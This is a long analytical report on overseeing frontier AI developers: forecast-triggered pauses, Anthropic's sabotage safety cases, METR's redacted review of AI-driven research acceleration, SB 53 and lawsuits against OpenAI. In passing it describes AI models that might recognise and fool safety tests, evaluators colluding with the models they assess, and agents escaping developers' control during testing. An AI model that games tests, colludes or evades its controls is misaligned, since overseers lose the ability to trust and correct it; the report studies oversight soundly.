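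*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes that regulators act on forecasts made with inside information. A government agency or its contractor would run several AI models as evaluators and give them read-only access to each developer's code, training runs and research notes. The evaluators would estimate the chance of specific disasters over the next one, three, six and twelve months if the developer's current plans went ahead. If the chance rose above a set level, the developer would have to pause. It could resume only after a human audit, and only if the forecast risk of resuming had fallen.

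Conditional commitments usually depend on what a model can already do. Abaluck worries that tests may reveal a dangerous ability too late, or measure the wrong abilities, and thinks forecasts would let regulators act earlier. The evaluators would work on isolated computers to protect trade secrets, and would release only their probabilities and sealed explanations for the regulator. This is a form of escrow in which the developer does not choose which forecasts to submit or open.

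Each forecast would have to specify five things, which Abaluck illustrates with an invented release of a future OpenAI model:

| Part of the forecast | Abaluck's example |
|---|---|
| The condition | OpenAI releases GPT-7 before 1 June 2028 without stronger safeguards against biological misuse |
| The outcome | An AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people |
| The deadline | 1 June 2029 |
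| The place | Anywhere in the world |
| The model's role | Access to GPT-7 was necessary or contributed substantially |

The last part would be the hardest to judge, since investigators would have to work out how much a model had helped the attackers.

The proposal depends on forecasts that AI models can't yet make reliably. By Abaluck's analysis, the best models are about as accurate as the median member of the public and worse than the best human forecasters. The evaluators might collude with the models they assess, and developers might hide evidence from them. Abaluck suggests using evaluators from different sources, not telling developers which ones are used, and punishing deliberate concealment, in some cases with criminal charges. The level of risk that should trigger a pause remains open, although Abaluck considers a 10 percent chance of extinction within a year clearly too high.

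It would also be difficult to tell whether the forecasts were any good. If a forecast of disaster stops a release, nobody can check what the release would have caused. Abaluck would therefore test the evaluators first on events that happen more often, such as release dates, benchmark results and minor security incidents. A good record on those would be encouraging, but an evaluator that can predict when a company will release a model may still be poor at predicting whether the model will help someone cause a pandemic.

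## Safety cases and risk reports reviewed by outsiders

Abaluck's automated evaluators, which would read every developer's private records, do not exist yet. But from August to October 2026, METR staff used Anthropic's internal data to examine how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They also checked what Anthropic had said publicly about this in one of the risk reports that its current scaling policy requires. These reports consist largely of safety cases, and a safety case that is sound when written can be wrong within months.

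### Why safety cases expire

A safety case depends on assumptions about what a model can do, how people use it and how well its safeguards work. A more capable model, a new use or a broken filter can make the case's conclusion wrong.

Developers can state some of these limits in advance. In 2025 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage and that the same was true of future models within a specified scope, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

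Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) contains a fuller example. Its main claim is that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, such as tampering with safety research, is "very low but not negligible". Anthropic supports this with four claims about the model and an account of its safeguards. The two right-hand columns of the table below list the assumptions behind each part and what would undermine it.

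| Part of the argument | Main evidence | Assumption | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. There was little reason to expect dangerous goals | Experience with earlier models, and the incentives in training | New models resemble old ones | A very different training method |
| 2. Tests found no dangerous goals that the model pursues consistently | An alignment assessment before release | The tests resemble real use | An incident that the tests did not predict |
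| 3. The model could not have undermined those tests | Its limited reliability on complex tasks, and tests of its ability to sabotage | The model cannot recognise and fool a test | A model that behaves better when it suspects a test |
| 4. The model has limited ability to reason out of sight or work alone for long | Tests of hidden reasoning and of long software tasks | **Abilities stay close to those of Opus 4.6 (first to expire)** | The next more capable model |
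| Safeguards limit the harm | Monitoring and security controls | The safeguards work as designed | A fault that nobody notices |

The fourth claim would stop being true first, because developers are deliberately making their models better at long tasks. The same improvement would weaken part of the third claim, because Anthropic's evidence that Opus 4.6 could not fool the tests includes the model's unreliability on complex work.

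The tests behind the fourth claim soon stopped being hard enough. In June METR (2026) ran a newer model, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it needed harder tasks to set a limit by testing alone.

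The risk of sabotage also depended on how Anthropic used its models. In February the company wrote that sabotage would be very unlikely if models were unreliable at complex technical work and people closely reviewed the models' work. It would be "highly plausible" if models routinely did significant technical work with very little oversight. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that by August Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's production systems. People may still have reviewed that code, but the company had moved some way towards the riskier situation.

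Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes a new argument, which starts from the claim that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The argument's stated limitations include that those capabilities might be stronger than Anthropic believes and might change suddenly as models grow. Anthropic also raised its rating for this risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

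The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes a safeguard failure, an eleven-month gap in the company's classifiers that Anthropic had not noticed earlier. After disclosing the gap, the company raised its rating of the risk that people would use its models to make known chemical or biological weapons.

Engineers of self-driving vehicles keep a safety case current while the product is in use by attaching measurable indicators to its claims and setting a limit for each one, under the safety standard UL 4600. If data from the road cross a limit, they have to re-examine the claim. For the February argument, the indicators could include the longest task a model completes reliably and the share of known attacks that the classifiers block each day. Anthropic mostly relies on a schedule instead, and in February expected to publish a new report every three to six months. A classifier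 that breaks the week after a report could stay broken until the next one, or longer if nobody tests it.

### METR's objections to the February report

METR had already reviewed the February report's section on automated research and development (R&D), in which Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe as very low. In May METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of how its staff used the model, and METR thought the results provided little information about the overall risk. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer to one question as a "no".

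From the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the rating. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of any public report that the model had automated research in an important field. It published its original review alongside an updated one that accounted for Anthropic's planned corrections, so readers can see what was wrong with the first version. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists internal research tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and the staff survey itself as important evidence that remained private in both reviews.

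METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before being able to do all of it. By August, Anthropic was reporting this kind of speed-up.

### What Anthropic told the public in August

The 186-page report published on 14 August covered February to July. In it, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", and rated the resulting risk as low.

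The factor of two matters because of a capability threshold in Anthropic's scaling policy. In July Anthropic set two conditions for what it calls dramatic acceleration:

- The company must "observe or expect" AI to progress at twice the normal rate. It measures this against both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it sustained over at least three model generations before AI contributed much to the research.
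- It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that progress seems likely to speed up further if the trend continues.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of the August report as less certain than the public one. Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

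In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it thought those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold, which it described as an early warning. It also concluded that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

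The public wording was misleading because it left out how close the estimate, 1.97, was to two and how uncertain Anthropic was about it. A reader in August would probably have thought the estimate was well below two. Anthropic can fairly reply that 1.97 is less than two and that it reported its best guess. Mowshowitz had earlier praised the company's openness, writing in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had disclosed many alarming things it did not have to. He was assuming that Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it", which readers of the public version could not check.

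### What METR saw and what it estimated

METR published a longer study on the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on computing power, staffing, AI use and model training.

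METR also saw benchmark scores for models that Anthropic had not released, and the dates when most employees got access to each model. A model can help with research for months before its public release, or without ever being released. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data, although METR got more access than it had expected.

METR got its estimate of 1.9 times the historical rate by comparing how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. Each score combines results from many benchmarks. The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 reflects only the uncertainty in those scores, but the estimate also depends on other choices.

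| Analysis | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 |
| Other assumptions about the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Values that would not have surprised METR | 1.3 to 3 |

METR has two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. This estimate applies to clearly specified tasks, and nobody knows how well it carries over to open-ended work. AP (2026) left out this qualification when it reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

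METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

In informal Slack polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that the 12-fold figure could be roughly consistent with a doubling of overall progress. Cotra works at METR but was not part of the study and did not see the unredacted version.

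The calculation starts from the fact that models improve through both more computing power and better algorithms. In Anthropic's example of an 81-fold gain in one year, algorithms have to improve 27-fold if computing power still only triples. That is three normal years of algorithmic progress, at a threefold gain each. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, the pace of algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour:

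(labour speed-up)<sup>1/2</sup> = 3, so labour speed-up = 3² = 9

Cotra allows for about four to nine at the start of the acceleration, and suggests about ten now because researchers find the easiest ideas first. The square root is a simplifying assumption, so the match with the Slack polls may be a coincidence.

METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 extends well below and well above the threshold of two, so the benchmark data cannot show which side Anthropic was on. METR's comparison period, March 2024 to October 2025, may also differ from the fastest sustained period that the policy requires. Brinsa notes that Anthropic's progress was relatively slow before late 2025, which could make the later acceleration look larger than it was. Karnofsky's buffer would help. If Anthropic had promised to act once the estimate passed, say, 1.5, it could not have postponed the decision while it argued about whether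 1.97 was close enough to two.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR was allowed to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR considered most informative for those conclusions. The company said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

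Anthropic's redactions include METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI, according to Cotra. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of what might slow further progress. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR had found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year. The findings about AI's contribution and the lack of a bottleneck matter most for what happens next, but readers have to take both on trust. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

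Anthropic's reason is plausible. A detailed account of how AI speeds up research could show rivals, including careless ones, how to do the same, so publishing it might increase the danger that METR was trying to measure. But the information is also commercially valuable, and outsiders cannot tell how much of it Anthropic withheld for safety and how much for profit.

Liam Byrne, chair of a British House of Commons committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask about the basis for the redactions. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

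### The threshold statement of 10 November

In early November, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, it wrote in its registration statement that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. False statements in such a filing can carry legal liability. Cotra compared METR's study with the wording of the policy and concluded that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

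On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

The policy allows this because it counts acceleration that the company either observes or expects. This approach also meant that Anthropic did not have to concede that it had crossed the threshold in July. Three months after the assessment of "not yet by a factor of 2", the company had reached the threshold on a different basis. METR thought the July models had plausibly crossed it already, and that question remains unresolved.

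Relying on expectations strengthens the safeguard in one respect, because a company that waits for proof may act too late. But Anthropic's statement gave no rate, date or probability for this expectation. If its next models improve more slowly than it expects, outsiders will have no figure to compare them with. The company could seal its estimate now and reveal it in a year, as it does with software flaws.

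Anthropic's rules on outside review treat a model that reaches the threshold as "highly capable". For such models, the company plans to have at least one expert and disinterested outsider review its risk reports. Reaching the threshold does not trigger an automatic pause. METR had already published its review of the R&D section by the time Anthropic said it had reached that point.

### Who chooses, pays, publishes and looks back

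METR produced two assessments for Anthropic's readers in autumn 2026, on very different terms. The September evaluation discussed below is from METR (2026), and the October review is from Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

| METR's work | What it could use | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and ten working days with the model | Could review and edit the summary, which METR then approved |
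| Review of the August report's section on misalignment, October | Only the internal version of the report | Could veto publication or redact any part |
| Study of research acceleration, November | Eleven weeks of internal data and interviews | Could redact non-public information, which METR could disclose |

Anthropic could have blocked the whole October review but redacted nothing. In November it had less power over the text, yet it removed most of the best evidence. The October review probably went unredacted because it was brief and contained few secrets. A reviewer who sees more will usually have more to leave out, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of a review's independence.

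In October, six METR staff received employee-like access to Anthropic, which compares them to bank examiners who work inside a bank. Under the terms Anthropic announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators*, it cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and have more limited rights to publish. Three weeks after the announcement, METR reported how much of its evidence was missing. Each redaction may have been narrow, but together they covered most of what a sceptical reader would want to see.

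OpenAI followed in mid-November, announcing agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication. Four assessors are harder to influence than one, and they may disagree in useful ways. But if each sees only its own part of the company, nobody may be able to judge the whole.

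Both companies chose their assessors, and no outside body can appoint one against either company's wishes. The Long-Term Benefit Trust's power over reviews of Anthropic's risk reports does give some say to people with less of a stake in the company's sales. Because METR works at both companies, much of what the public learns about these two leading developers now depends on one nonprofit's judgment.

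METR took no money from Anthropic for the acceleration study, though it used free access to the company's models, mostly for analysing data. Unlike Larkmoor's security firm, it therefore had no fee to lose, but it still needs Anthropic's permission to conduct further reviews. METR said publicly that the August report was less informative than it should have been, which is some evidence that this dependence had not stopped it from criticising the company.

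An outside reviewer's ability to examine past records matters most for old promises. METR compared a public claim from August with the private document it was based on, and judged whether the claim had been accurate for the models that existed on 15 July. An assessor with similar access at OpenAI could compare the company's 2023 pledge of a fifth of its compute with its allocation records, and settle a dispute that journalists and senators could not. OpenAI would first have to agree to let the assessor examine the pledge.

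### Beyond the reach of a scorecard

Neither the AI Safety Index's method nor that of Wang and colleagues would have detected the difference between the two versions of the August report. Both would have given Anthropic credit for publishing a long risk report and having outsiders review it, but neither could have detected the estimate just below two, the indicator at 1.97 or the sentence about plausibly exceeding the threshold.

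Including the unreleased models also raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. The results no longer fit the explanation that Anthropic made one large jump with its Mythos models and then returned to its old pace, which, as Mowshowitz explains, someone could argue from the public models alone.

METR relied on records that Anthropic gave it and did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems, so it could have missed a problem that appeared only in documents it never saw. The review was also slow compared with the research it was studying. It appeared 83 days after the August report and almost four months after 15 July, the date of the models in question. If research moves at twice its old rate, four months bring as much progress as eight used to. Anthropic could shorten this delay by giving reviewers the private draft before publication and releasing their verdict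 on the same day as the report.

METR's reasoning is the hardest thing for outsiders to check. A second evaluator with the same access could repeat the analysis and publish only whether it agreed, which would reveal nothing new to Anthropic's competitors. Britain's AI Security Institute would be an obvious candidate because it already works with Anthropic on the safety and security of its models.

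## When a published promise becomes a legal duty

METR could publicly criticise Anthropic's August report, but it could not penalise the company. SB 53, a California law that took effect on 1 January 2026, lets the state's attorney general seek a penalty when a developer breaks certain published safety promises. Each company still writes its own promises, and the law requires it to keep them until it changes them.

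### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, and that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting their affiliates.

Such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights and the risks of using models inside the company.

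The law sets no minimum standard for any of the ten. A California State Assembly committee noted that an earlier draft "does not prescribe any particular standards for these plans". A company therefore complies if it follows its own framework, even a weak one. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that the legislature weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied against it.

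Several other rules bear on the cases in earlier sections:

- **Changes.** A company that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. Google DeepMind would now have to explain dropping its "2x" example, if the change was material.
- **New models.** A company must publish a summary of its risk assessments no later than the day it releases a model. Google could still have argued about Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the rule exempts access that is mainly for developing or evaluating a model.
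- **False statements.** A company may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, how it manages that risk, or whether it follows its framework. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.
- **Redactions.** A company must describe what kind of information it has removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years.
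- **Employees.** Staff who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents may report violations to the attorney general, and their contracts may not prevent it. A researcher who knows only that a team is short of computing power might not qualify.

Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on how serious it is, and only the attorney general can sue for it. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the maximum is 0.2 percent of that revenue. The law does not specify whether a breach that lasts a year counts as one violation or many.

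### A missed date under SB 53

Suppose Larkmoor, the imaginary developer, is large enough for the law to apply. In January 2027 Larkmoor writes in its framework that by 30 June 2028 nobody will be able to copy its model weights without the approval of two employees. The system for enforcing this isn't ready in time.

| What Larkmoor does | What the attorney general could penalise |
|---|---|
| Leaves the framework as it is and says nothing | The failure to follow the framework |
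| Leaves the framework as it is and reports that it is following it | The same failure, and probably a false statement |
| On 15 July 2028, moves the date to 2029 and publishes its reason | The failure between 1 and 15 July |
| On 1 June 2028, moves the date to 2029 and publishes its reason | Nothing, unless the reason is misleading |
| Had made the promise only in a blog post | Nothing for missing the date, but possibly a misleading statement about how it manages risk |

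Larkmoor can therefore avoid the penalty by amending its framework before the deadline, but not after it. The law requires the company to justify the change, but the justification doesn't have to be good. Larkmoor could truthfully write that it needed the engineers for another product, and it could postpone the date again in 2029.

Because the law allows 30 days for publication, Larkmoor's board could also change the date on 29 June and publish the change on 29 July, so the public would still see the old promise on the day it fell due. The attorney general could argue that only the published framework counts, but the law does not settle the point. Anthropic's 2023 policy was stricter because it required the company to publish changes before acting on them.

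A company can also choose which of its promises to put in the framework. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. If a court accepts that division, missing a goal on Anthropic's Roadmap would be closer to breaking a promise in Larkmoor's blog post than to breaching an SB 53 framework.

The first public accusation under SB 53 concerned an ambiguous rule. Fortune (2026) reported in February that The Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said that the model had reached that level of risk but that OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards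 in place.

OpenAI replied that this reading was wrong but conceded that its wording was "ambiguous". It had given a narrower reading in the safety report it published with the model. If the attorney general accepted this defence, a company could reduce its obligations on release day by explaining what it had meant. If the explanation changed the rule, OpenAI arguably had to amend the framework and justify the change. No penalty under SB 53 appears to have become public by early December 2026.

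### New York and the European Union

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it close to California's law. The original bill would have banned developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under the agreed version, large developers must publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody has tested it yet.

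Duties under the European Union's AI Act depend less on what a company has promised. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce severe risks, test their models, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore owe €300 million.

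Companies can use the EU's voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to write a framework and log how and why they change it. If Larkmoor signed and then postponed its security system, it would have to log its reasons, as in California. But it would still have a legal duty to protect its models adequately, and the Commission could decide it was failing to do so regardless of the new date.

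Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) recommends a similar duty for the United States that would bar companies from releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. Federal law could also weaken the state rules, since SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Trump administration has focused on removing rules it considers burdensome, while the states have continued to legislate.

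### The suits over what OpenAI said and did

Consumer-protection laws apply to AI companies as they do to other businesses. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in separate but coordinated cases. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November. The states base their claims on OpenAI's statements, its conduct or both.

| State | What OpenAI allegedly said | What OpenAI allegedly did |
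|---|---|---|
| Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia | Made unfounded claims that its products were safe (the main charge) | Collected children's data without proper consent |
| Montana | The same | The same, including a claim under state privacy law |
| Iowa | The same | The same, with a separate count over its testing of autonomous agents |
| California | Assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control | Tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards |

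The eight suits deal mostly with harm to ChatGPT's users, especially children. But *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states also cite OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge of computing power for safety research as part of what they call a façade of safety. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would continue to do so, according to the Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

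The pledge will be difficult to use as proof of deception, because breaking a promise does not show that it was false when made. The states would have a stronger argument if OpenAI never intended to keep the pledge, or claimed to be keeping it when it was not. OpenAI's 2024 reply to the senators is more useful to the states than the 2023 announcement, because in the reply the company said it was still keeping the pledge. Consumer law mainly concerns claims that could influence customers, and OpenAI can answer that few people chose ChatGPT because of its research budget. Even so, the states could use the cases to demand the allocation records that the senators and journalists never saw.

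California's suit against OpenAI concerns the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. Some states had warned OpenAI in August, in the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), that it might have violated consumer-protection law. California Attorney General Bonta alleges in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI misled people about how well it monitored and isolated its models during testing. OpenAI learned that it had lost control of the models only when Hugging Face told it days later.

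The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. The claim about misleading statements depends on what OpenAI told people, but the nuisance claim concerns the danger itself, so OpenAI could lose on it even if it had never promised anything. OpenAI's spokesperson said that every major AI laboratory had identified the same challenge and that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

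SB 53's reporting rules do not clearly cover the break-in. A loss of control counts as a reportable incident only if someone dies or is injured. A model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls can also count, but only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. SB 53 leaves other legal duties in place, so California can also use its older laws.

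The older laws could also cost OpenAI more than SB 53. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation of the Unfair Competition Law, along with restitution, any profits from the alleged violations and binding orders. At that rate, 400 violations would match SB 53's maximum penalty for one. California courts have sometimes counted a violation for each person a business misled, so a false claim to a large audience could be very expensive.

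The investigation has already uncovered information that a scorecard could not. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Bonta also complains that OpenAI answered subpoenas with a "smattering of publicly available information" and redacted messages, so legal powers do not guarantee quick access to records.

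Four advocacy groups are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same law in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Their case starts from what the companies' models did, including an alleged attempt to hack a university's digital library. Private parties can sue under this law only if they have lost money or property, which may be hard to show for groups concerned mainly with public safety.

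### Safety statements in a share offering

Anthropic's statement that it had met its threshold for accelerated research appears in a registration statement, the document that a company files before it sells shares to the public. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue if this document misstates an important fact or is misleading because it omits one. They don't have to prove that the company intended to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable unless they investigated with reasonable care, so they too have a reason to check a safety claim before it appears.

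American securities law usually gives forecasts some protection if the company warns readers of the risks, but the statutory protection does not cover initial public offerings. In *Omnicare* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a company can be liable even for a sincere opinion in a registration statement if it misleads a reasonable investor by leaving out facts about the basis for that opinion.

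Anthropic's August risk report is an example. If the company had put only its public claim about the acceleration in its registration statement, investors could have argued that they also needed the less certain private estimate. That would have given the company a strong reason to publish the estimate or describe the uncertainty.

But securities law protects investors, who do not always lose money when a company is careless about safety. News that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research might even have raised the price of its shares. A person harmed by a model could sue under Section 11 only if they had bought the shares.

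Section 11 is also poorly suited to distant deadlines. A court judges a registration statement by what was true when it took effect, and buyers generally have no more than three years to sue. If a company sincerely promised in 2026 to finish a safeguard by 2030 and then abandoned the work in 2028, the law would not cover the broken promise. Once its shares trade publicly, the company has to file regular reports. Investors can also sue over misleading statements outside the offering documents, but they usually have to prove that the company acted deliberately or recklessly.

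### Whether liability makes companies promise less

A cautious lawyer might advise a company to avoid dates, write "may" instead of "will" and keep ambitious goals out of any document with legal force. SB 53 gives some support to this advice, because its good-faith exemption covers statements but not a failure to follow the framework. Larkmoor could work hard on its security system, miss the date by a week and still owe a penalty, while a rival that had made no promises would not.

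Several companies weakened their promises before Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, so liability may not be the main reason the wording is vague. In April, OpenAI gave itself the right to relax its requirements after a careless release by a rival. In August, xAI wrote only that it "may utilize" thresholds, and in September, shortly before the signing, Google DeepMind dropped its "2x" example. The companies could have been preparing for regulation, since California's legislature had passed a broader AI bill in 2024, which Newsom vetoed. But competition explains the weaker wording at least as well.

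Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause five months after the signing, which fits the objection better. However, Karnofsky had wanted the rewrite since February 2025, and both he and the company gave other reasons for it. The new policy also contains more dates than the old one, although Anthropic calls them goals rather than "hard commitments". This is some evidence that a company facing liability may keep its specific targets but avoid making them binding. The evidence is weak because the same companies faced new laws and stronger competition at the same time.

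OpenAI has moved in the other direction. It lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 Fortune (2026) reported that it wanted the law to go further. An expert told the magazine that stricter rules could help OpenAI by hindering its competitors. The company was also under pressure after the break-in at Hugging Face. Its change suggests that a large developer may accept more liability if its rivals must too.

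Legislators can reduce companies' incentive to promise less. SB 53 already ties the penalty to the severity of the violation, so the attorney general could seek a very small penalty from a company that missed an ambitious date and announced it immediately, and a much larger one from a company that concealed the failure. The legislature could go further and exempt companies from penalties if they disclose a miss within a week and publish a credible new date.

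A legal minimum would help more, because a company cannot escape it by promising less. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations for such a minimum. The state, rather than the companies, would set baseline standards, and independent testers would check compliance during training, development and deployment. The state could also order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency. Unlike the voluntary Accord in Washington, these rules would bind companies whether or not they agreed, but the legislature would first have to adopt them.

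California has started to regulate the people who would do some of the checking. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes two laws that Newsom signed in September. One sets out how to designate independent verification organisations, and the other creates a registry of AI auditors. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both because they would give California its own auditing rules while national and international standards were still being developed. OpenAI supported them. The registry is not due until 1 January 2029, six months after Larkmoor's deadline.

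## Why promises lapse unnoticed: evidence from expired corporate climate targets

Few dated AI safety promises have come due, so they provide little evidence of how often companies keep long-term promises or what happens when they don't. Corporate climate targets provide much more, because companies have been setting dated goals for cutting greenhouse gas emissions since at least 2010, and more than a thousand had goals that ended in 2020.

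### What became of the 2020 targets

*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) traced 1,041 companies with expired emissions targets. These companies directly emitted 2.5 billion tons of greenhouse gases in 2020, about 5 percent of the world's total. The data came from CDP, formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project, which asks companies every year about their targets and progress. The study included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80 percent of a company's direct emissions, or of the emissions from the energy it bought.

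A target counted as met if the company's latest entry reported full progress, and as missed if the company was still reporting on it in 2021 and had fallen short. It counted as "disappeared" if the company stopped reporting on it before 2021 without having met it, but kept answering the survey. For example, Finnair's financial statements did not mention its 2020 target when that year arrived, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). The airline had set new targets for 2025 and 2045 instead.

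| Outcome | Companies | Share | Announced the outcome in a press release | Received press coverage of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met | 633 | 60.8% | 12 | 48 |
| Missed | 88 | 8.5% | 0 | 3 |
| Disappeared | 320 | 30.7% | 0 | 0 |

The 320 companies whose targets disappeared cut emissions about as much, as a group, as the companies that met their targets, and some had replaced their targets with more ambitious ones for later years. But they had been more likely to fall behind schedule. Where the target was for total emissions, Jiang and colleagues could work out the result from the company's reported emissions, and 63.2 percent of these companies would have missed. If the same share applied to all 320, then about 290 of the 1,041 companies fell short, counting those that reported a miss. That is 28 percent, more than three times the share that reported a miss. The pandemic explains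 little of the disappearance, because only 15 percent of the targets disappeared in 2020.

The true record may be worse, because the companies reported their own progress and the researchers left out any that had stopped answering the survey. The researchers also counted a company as successful if it met one target but stopped reporting on another.

### How outsiders reacted

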